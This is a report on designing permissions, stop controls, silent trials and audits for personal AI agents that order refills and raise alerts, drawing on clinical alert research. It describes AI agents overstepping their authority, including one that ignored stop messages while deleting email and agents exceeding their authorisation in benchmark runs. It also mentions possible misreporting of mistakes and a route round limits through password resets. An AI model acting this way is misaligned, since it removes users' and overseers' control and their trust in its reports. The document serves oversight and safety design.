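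Yue had already tried to make the agent cautious by deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The three stop messages that Willison describes had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. Accounts differ on how much mail it deleted.

The messages failed because they went to the agent she was trying to stop. A working stop control has to cut off the agent's access or end its process, whether or not the agent cooperates.

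*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority, using 286 tasks. The researchers built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, varying the settings, pressures and consequences. Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions the user had not authorised. For example, an agent was allowed to read a programming forum to diagnose an error but not to post there from the user's account.

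The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible in the test environment to see what agents would do without external barriers. Every task had a permitted way to finish, and agents could consult a simulated user. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. Each of these 24 combinations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

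Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations, and was almost identical at low and high reasoning effort (19.3% and 19.1%). Three of the models finished about 95% of tasks, but being able to do the work did not ensure that they stayed within its limits. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so protecting an agent from hackers isn't enough to keep it within its authority.

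The paper overstates the risk in everyday use when it suggests that agents will overstep in one of every five delegated tasks. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, and most everyday requests are probably less likely to lead to this. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, the study may have missed some risks, because the researchers counted only actions they had specified in advance and used short tasks.

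Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because more cautious agents may ask more. The simulated user always refused unauthorised actions, which real users often fail to do.

Agents can also collect more information than they need. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 25,207 runs by 13 models in tasks with no attacker and a feasible way to stay within bounds. The most common problem was collecting too much data early in the task. A designer should therefore limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change.

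### Writing a permission for refills

In the running case, refills are a good candidate for acting alone because the drug, dose and pharmacy rarely change. The following permission is a design proposal, and the user's pharmacist should check its medical conditions:

> The agent may order my current blood-pressure tablet, at its current strength, from my usual pharmacy, while the prescription has refills left. It may spend up to $20 on an order and $260 in any 12 months. It may order up to 37 tablets in any 25 days and 390 in any 12 months. It must stop and ask if the price is higher, the tablet or dose changes, someone prescribes another drug, I report a side effect, or a doctor or pharmacist tells me to wait. This permission ends after 12 months unless I renew it.

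Limiting the number of orders instead of tablets would be simpler, but it could cause a shortage. Suppose the price rises to $22 and the user doesn't answer, so the agent buys the week's supply they agreed to as a fallback. If it could place only one order a month, it couldn't buy the remaining tablets a week later. The limit of 37 tablets allows both a week's supply and a normal 30-tablet refill.

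These caps also make the worst case easy to calculate. If the user takes one tablet a day and the agent orders as many as it can, the user ends the year with 25 spare tablets and has spent at most $260, compared with about $183 at the usual price of $15. The caps don't stop the agent from ordering a tablet that is no longer right for the user, so the permission also lists changes that require the agent to ask.

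When one of these changes occurs, the agent must ask early enough for someone to answer before the tablets run out. Suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs is dangerous, so just blocking the order isn't a safe fallback. If the price is the only change, the agent can buy the agreed week's supply. If the reason for the change is medical, it should contact the pharmacist or doctor and follow the escalation ladder.

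#### Enforcing the limits

The agent shouldn't have the user's pharmacy password. A small separate program can hold it, accept a request for the usual refill, check the limits and place the order. If the agent works in a browser where the user is fully logged in, the limits are again only instructions. A payment card with a $20 limit is a useful backup, but it wouldn't stop a cheap order for the wrong drug.

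An agent that can read the user's email could get around this arrangement by requesting a new pharmacy password and opening the reset link. The pharmacy account should require a second confirmation on the user's phone, and the mail connection should hide password-reset messages from the agent. The separate program needs to show the agent only the number of tablets left, the price and the order's status, not the user's whole medical record.

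#### Making mistakes visible and reversible

Pharmacies generally can't take back medicine once the user has left with it, but the user can often cancel the order before collecting it. If the pharmacy needs two days to fill an order, the agent could place it ten days before the tablets run out and immediately tell the user how to cancel.

Each order should also leave a record that the user can understand:

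> **9 March, 10:05 a.m.** I ordered 30 of your usual blood-pressure tablets for $15. You have 10 left. The order will be ready on 11 March, and you can cancel it until the pharmacy prepares it.

The separate program should write this entry from the pharmacy's confirmation, because the agent could misreport its own mistake. Users also need access to the record so that a patient, for example, can notice a wrong dose. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log the AI's decisions, but exempts its AI service from the usual duty to give patients their medical records.

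#### Stopping the agent

A stop button on the user's phone should disable the separate program's access to the pharmacy and freeze the card. The button has to work even when the agent is busy or its computer is offline. The developer should test it in the middle of an order rather than ask the agent whether it would stop.

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel an order that the pharmacy already has, and the user still needs tablets. The confirmation should cover both:

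> The agent can no longer order medicine. The pharmacy is still preparing an order placed at 10:05 this morning. You can call them to cancel it, but without that order your tablets will run out on 19 March.

#### Widening the permission

The user can start with a narrow permission and extend it in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare each refill and wait for approval | The user has checked three correct orders, and the developer has reviewed enough orders from other users |
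| 2 | Order within the caps and tell the user at once | Six months have passed without an error, and the developer's reviews still support it |
| 3 | Order within the caps and list the order in the next summary | The developer keeps reviewing a sample |

Three correct refills confirm that the drug, pharmacy and payment details are right, but they are too few to show how often the agent makes mistakes. The developer has to pool many users' orders to estimate that. If reviewers find no errors in 250 orders, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 orders without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error, so reviewers should compare each order with the prescription and the pharmacy's record before they see the agent's explanation.

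After a wrong order, the agent should go back to the first stage until someone finds the cause. A major change to its model or software should also trigger a new review, because the earlier results came from a different system. Good performance with this tablet doesn't justify letting the agent order other drugs.

When the prescription runs out of refills, the agent can ask the doctor's office for a renewal, but it can't approve one. If the user lives in Utah and chooses Doctronic, the agent could open the form and fill in the pharmacy's address, but the user should answer the health questions. If the agent reported no side effects because it had found none in the user's mail, the renewal could go through without anyone having asked the user about them.

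## Testing the policy and correcting it in use

The refill permission, the caps on questions and the escalation ladder all depend on guesses about how often things go wrong. A developer can check many of these guesses before launch without interrupting anyone. The checks have to continue after launch, because users, models and connected services change. Medicine offers few examples of this continued checking. Of the 106 randomised trials of decision-support software that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 31 reported testing the software and only three reported monitoring its performance over time.

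### Silent running before launch

In silent running, a system works on live data and records what it would have done, but it sends no messages and changes nothing. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every half hour for 90 days, a model estimated each patient's risk of a crisis such as a cardiac arrest, but staff never saw its alerts.

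The model warned of 73% of the 99 crises between 1 and 24 hours ahead. The hospital's existing software did so for 39%, and twice-daily staff meetings to identify high-risk patients for 23%, though staff used a broader definition of risk. The researchers had chosen a threshold that caught 80% of crises in older records, so the model did somewhat worse in live use. Only 4% of its alerts were true, a rate the researchers concede may be too low for alerts that interrupt people. Live use also revealed intermittent failures in the data connection, which a test on stored records would have missed.

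*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent running, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney. This happened mainly because the developers had trained it on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the area under the curve to about 0.85.

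To test an agent this way, a developer could recruit volunteers for four weeks. The agent would log which of the five responses it would have chosen for each matter, with the wording and the time, while the volunteers ran their own affairs as usual. The log should apply the planned caps and delays too, because these can change the results a great deal:

- *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for nine symptoms. The simulation limited alarms for each symptom to 10% of treatments, but together they preceded 35.7% of treatments.
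- *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled what happens when a hospital mutes repeat alerts. The area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

Estimating the number of messages is easy, since the developer can count them in the log, separately for each volunteer.

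Missed cases are harder to find. One method is to work backwards from known events. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, in *2024 SMFM Global Congress Abstracts*, reviewed hospital stays for childbirth that included a sepsis diagnosis, looking for cases with no alert before the diagnosis. A developer can do the same with every late refill and missed appointment. But this finds only misses that led to a recorded event, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the matters the agent would not have raised.

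Suppose the agent would have raised 600 matters that deserved attention and stayed silent about 100,000 other matters. Reviewers read 500 of the silent ones and find two that the user needed to hear about. That suggests about 400 misses overall, so the agent caught roughly 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, which would put the share caught between roughly 90% and 30%. Reading more of the records where a miss is likely or dangerous, such as those about medicines, would narrow the range where it matters most.

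Silent running can't show whether people will read a message or how they will respond to it. It is also the wrong way to test emergency instructions, because the agent can't just log the warning when a volunteer reports chest pain. The developer should first test those messages on invented cases, then have the agent send them to volunteers from the first day.

### What to measure after launch

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
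|---|---|---|
| Messages per user per week | Everything the agent sends, including urgent warnings and approval requests | An average hides the few users who receive the most |
| Share acted on | Messages followed by the relevant action within a set time, according to records rather than clicks | It can rise because the agent has stopped sending useful messages, or because users obey bad ones |
| Share judged appropriate | Messages that reviewers consider worth sending, given what the agent knew | It covers only messages the agent sent, and reviewers' criteria differ |
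| Missed escalations | Matters that should have reached a person and didn't, or arrived too late | The known cases are only those that someone noticed |
| Time to response | Time from sending a message until someone accepts the matter | A median that leaves out unanswered messages looks too good |
| Undone actions | Share of the agent's actions that the user reverses within 30 days | Users can't reverse mistakes they haven't noticed |
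| Users who switch messages off | Share who mute a type of message or the whole agent | Others may ignore the messages without muting them |

Several of these measures have misled hospitals or could easily have done so. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that one alert appeared 12,872 times a week before a redesign and 42,527 times a week afterwards. Because the alert appeared more often, the share of appearances that led to a click fell from more than half to about 14%, even though clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods.

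The share of messages acted on can also rise without any benefit. In *Alert to Action*, staff at 14 hospitals acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts fell. If that number fell by more than 29%, staff acted on fewer alerts in total. Muting can also raise the share. If a fifth of users act on 5% of their messages and the rest act on 30%, the average is 25%. Once the first group mutes the agent, the average rises to 30%, although the remaining users respond as they did before.

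A tool whose alerts are usually right can still miss many cases. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a hospital tool whose most serious alerts were right 60% of the time in live use but caught 14% of deteriorations. A standard early-warning score of 7 or more was right 16% of the time but caught 38%. A developer who reviewed only the alerts would have preferred the first tool, even though it missed more deteriorations.

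Reviewing records can help explain why people dismiss alerts. In a trial across 38 clinics, clinicians overrode or dismissed 83% of alerts about treating headaches, and the alerts did not improve patients' headaches. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports that, in the records reviewers checked, 46% of patients were unsuitable for the alert because they had no confirmed diagnosis of a primary headache disorder or were already seeing a neurologist. Only 15 of the 205 clinicians who saw the alert gave feedback, so a developer shouldn't wait for complaints before reviewing records.

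A live warning also changes the outcome it predicts. If the agent warns that the tablets will run out on Friday and the user orders more, they don't run out, and the warning can look like a false alarm. The cleanest solution is to assign versions of a message at random and compare the results. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes one such five-week test. Nurses had said they weren't sure they could order flu vaccines without a doctor's signature, so the team added a line saying they could, but it made almost no difference. Without the comparison, the team might have kept the new wording and assumed it had solved the problem.

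### Auditing silent actions and unsent messages

Users can approve or complain about only what they see. If the agent wrongly files a hospital letter as advertising without the user seeing it, the user won't refuse the action, undo it or respond slowly, so every measure based on user reactions looks fine. Research on hospital alerts has a similar gap, as only seven of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported how many events the alerts caught or missed.

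The developer has to randomly sample both the actions the agent took without messaging the user and the matters it decided not to raise. Reviewers should see the original email or reading, not just the agent's summary. This exposes people's private mail to reviewers, so users should agree to it first, and the software should remove names where it can.

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen silent actions and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

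$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. When reviewers find no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions checked. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the action. An agent that takes 20 silent actions a day takes 7,300 a year, so a 1% rate would mean 73 serious errors a year for each user. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 actions without finding an error.

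A mixed sample can also provide almost no information about the actions that matter most. If only three of the 300 were refill orders, the upper bound for refills is 63%. The developer should sample each kind of action separately and check every example of the rarest and most dangerous kinds. If no practical sample could rule out a severe harm, the action belongs in the fixed categories that always need a person's decision.

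### When warnings stop without anyone noticing

A policy that worked at launch can fail after a change elsewhere. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for existing patients, whose records held the old code, but failed for new ones, so the number of alerts declined slowly. The hospital discovered the problem in February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert on test patients. By then, it had failed to appear an estimated 9,774 times.

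The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found another failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped appearing because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to its rule, apparently by accident. Over 850 days, it failed to appear about 177,000 times. The number of children affected was much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one child. The study did not measure whether any were harmed.

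Users noticed excess alerts much faster. After a software upgrade, the system produced about 860,000 extra alerts within days, including advice to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, and many users reported the problem immediately. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 hospital informatics chiefs, 27 of whom had experienced a malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only nine from ongoing testing. The respondents were not a representative sample, but Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar failures across several organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

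An agent depends on even more outside services. If the pharmacy renames the user's tablet, the agent may stop recognising it and send no refill reminder, and the user will probably assume there are plenty left. The developer can catch this with a test account for an invented user whose tablets are always about to run out. If the account misses a reminder, the software notifies the developer. Test accounts need regular replacement, since one created before the amiodarone code changed would have kept receiving the alert and hidden the fault.

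Developers also need to check changes to the agent's model. When four American health systems adopted the new Epic sepsis model, the old one kept scoring patients silently, which let Wong and colleagues compare the two on the same people. Before an upgrade, a developer can run the new model silently beside the current one and review the cases where they disagree.

### Planted test cases for people

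Testing the software on invented accounts takes none of the user's attention. Planting errors to test people is more difficult, and is easiest to justify for paid reviewers. If reviewers catch only 40 of 50 errors planted among the actions they audit, they probably miss about a fifth of real errors too. If they found no errors in 300 actions, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from about 1% to 1.2%, or more if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

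A developer could also plant a false approval request to see whether users are still checking. If 500 users each got one and 60% refused it, the true refusal rate would probably be between 56% and 64%. At 15 seconds per user, the test would take about two hours in total. But the developer shouldn't use a single request to grade individual users.

Planted requests could do much more harm by weakening trust. Someone who learns that the agent sometimes invents requests may suspect that the next strange one is also a test, and approve it in the belief that nothing will happen. Planted requests can also distort what they measure, because a user who normally sees one real mistake a year would see two after a single planted one, and might become more careful than usual. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured how many people caught the commands, but not whether such tests make users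 more attentive or less trusting.

Users should therefore agree to planted requests during setup and be able to opt out. The software must block the planted action whatever the user answers, and reveal the test straight away. It should never plant a health warning, because a false warning could frighten users, and those who suspect a test could ignore a real warning.

### Removing and repairing messages

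Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which clinicians and other staff volunteered to review alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital started with 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week. Staff accepted them 1.5% of the time. Each volunteer checked when an alert appeared, how people responded and what the medical evidence said, then proposed a change, tested it and monitored the result.

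In two rounds of about three months each, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 unchanged. After adjustment for other changes over the period, alerts appeared about 71,000 fewer times a week, a drop of 15%. More than half of that drop came from turning off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, so a developer should probably review the most frequent messages first.

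McCoy and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure whether patients did better or worse. Fewer interruptions are worth having, but a prize for removing the most clicks could tempt people to remove a useful warning. Vanderbilt had some protection against this because volunteers also earned points for analysis, so they could score without removing anything. The programme's sponsors or clinical committees also made the final decisions, according to the medical center's news service (VUMC, 2022).

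An agent's developer could review each type of message twice a year. Before retiring a low-risk type, the developer could withhold it from a random half of users for a month and check whether they miss anything they needed. The developer shouldn't do this with warnings about serious harm.

### Rules for changing a permission

The developer should write down the rules and the acceptable error rates before seeing any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing figure is good enough. The following rules are a proposal:

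| Change | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the permission immediately | One serious harm, one action outside the permission, or a stop button that fails | The agent orders the wrong strength of tablet, so every user with that version goes back to approving refills |
| Tighten it | The audit's upper bound exceeds the agreed limit, users undo clearly more actions than before, or a connected service changes | The pharmacy changes its product codes, so the agent prepares orders but doesn't place them until the tests pass |
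| Loosen it | The upper bound is below the limit in two reviews in a row, every known miss has an explanation and a fix, and the user agrees | The agent lists routine refills in a summary instead of reporting each one at once |
| Retire a message | Reviewers judge most examples unnecessary, and withholding it causes no detectable problem | The agent stops reporting refill prices that change by a few cents |

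Reviewers can withdraw a permission after one serious error, but they need a large sample before expanding one. If the agreed limit for wrong refill orders is 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 orders without an error, which would take one user with a monthly refill 250 years.

A developer can tighten the policy by lowering the agent's spending limit, or by having it save drafts or send the matter to a pharmacist. Asking more questions could make users less careful with all of them. Adding a warning after every missed case will gradually rebuild the alert overload that programmes like Clickbusters try to remove.

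### Who decides

A company that profits when people open its app has a reason to keep unnecessary messages, and a company that sells its agent as autonomous has a reason to remove approval requests and treat the silence that follows as success. Neither company should be the only judge of whether its agent has earned more freedom.

Companies are often involved in testing their own medical AI products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial tools that analyse images of the eye. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and seven of the tools had no published peer-reviewed evidence. This gives outsiders little to check the companies' results against, though it doesn't show that those results are wrong. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, wants these trials to be mandatory before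 hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Until something similar applies to personal agents, it would be reasonable to make tightening a permission easier than loosening it. The user, the developer's safety staff or a pharmacist who spots a problem should each be able to tighten or suspend a permission immediately, without anyone else's consent. Loosening one should require the user's agreement and the approval of a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on engagement, sales or the number of tasks the agent completes alone. For medicines and health warnings, that reviewer should be a clinician.

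An outside auditor should choose the random samples, since a company that picks its own can avoid cases that might reflect badly on it. The auditor should also publish the number of actions checked, the errors found and any change to the agreed limits. A small developer that cannot afford an outside auditor can keep the agent's permissions narrow, so that fewer actions need an audit.
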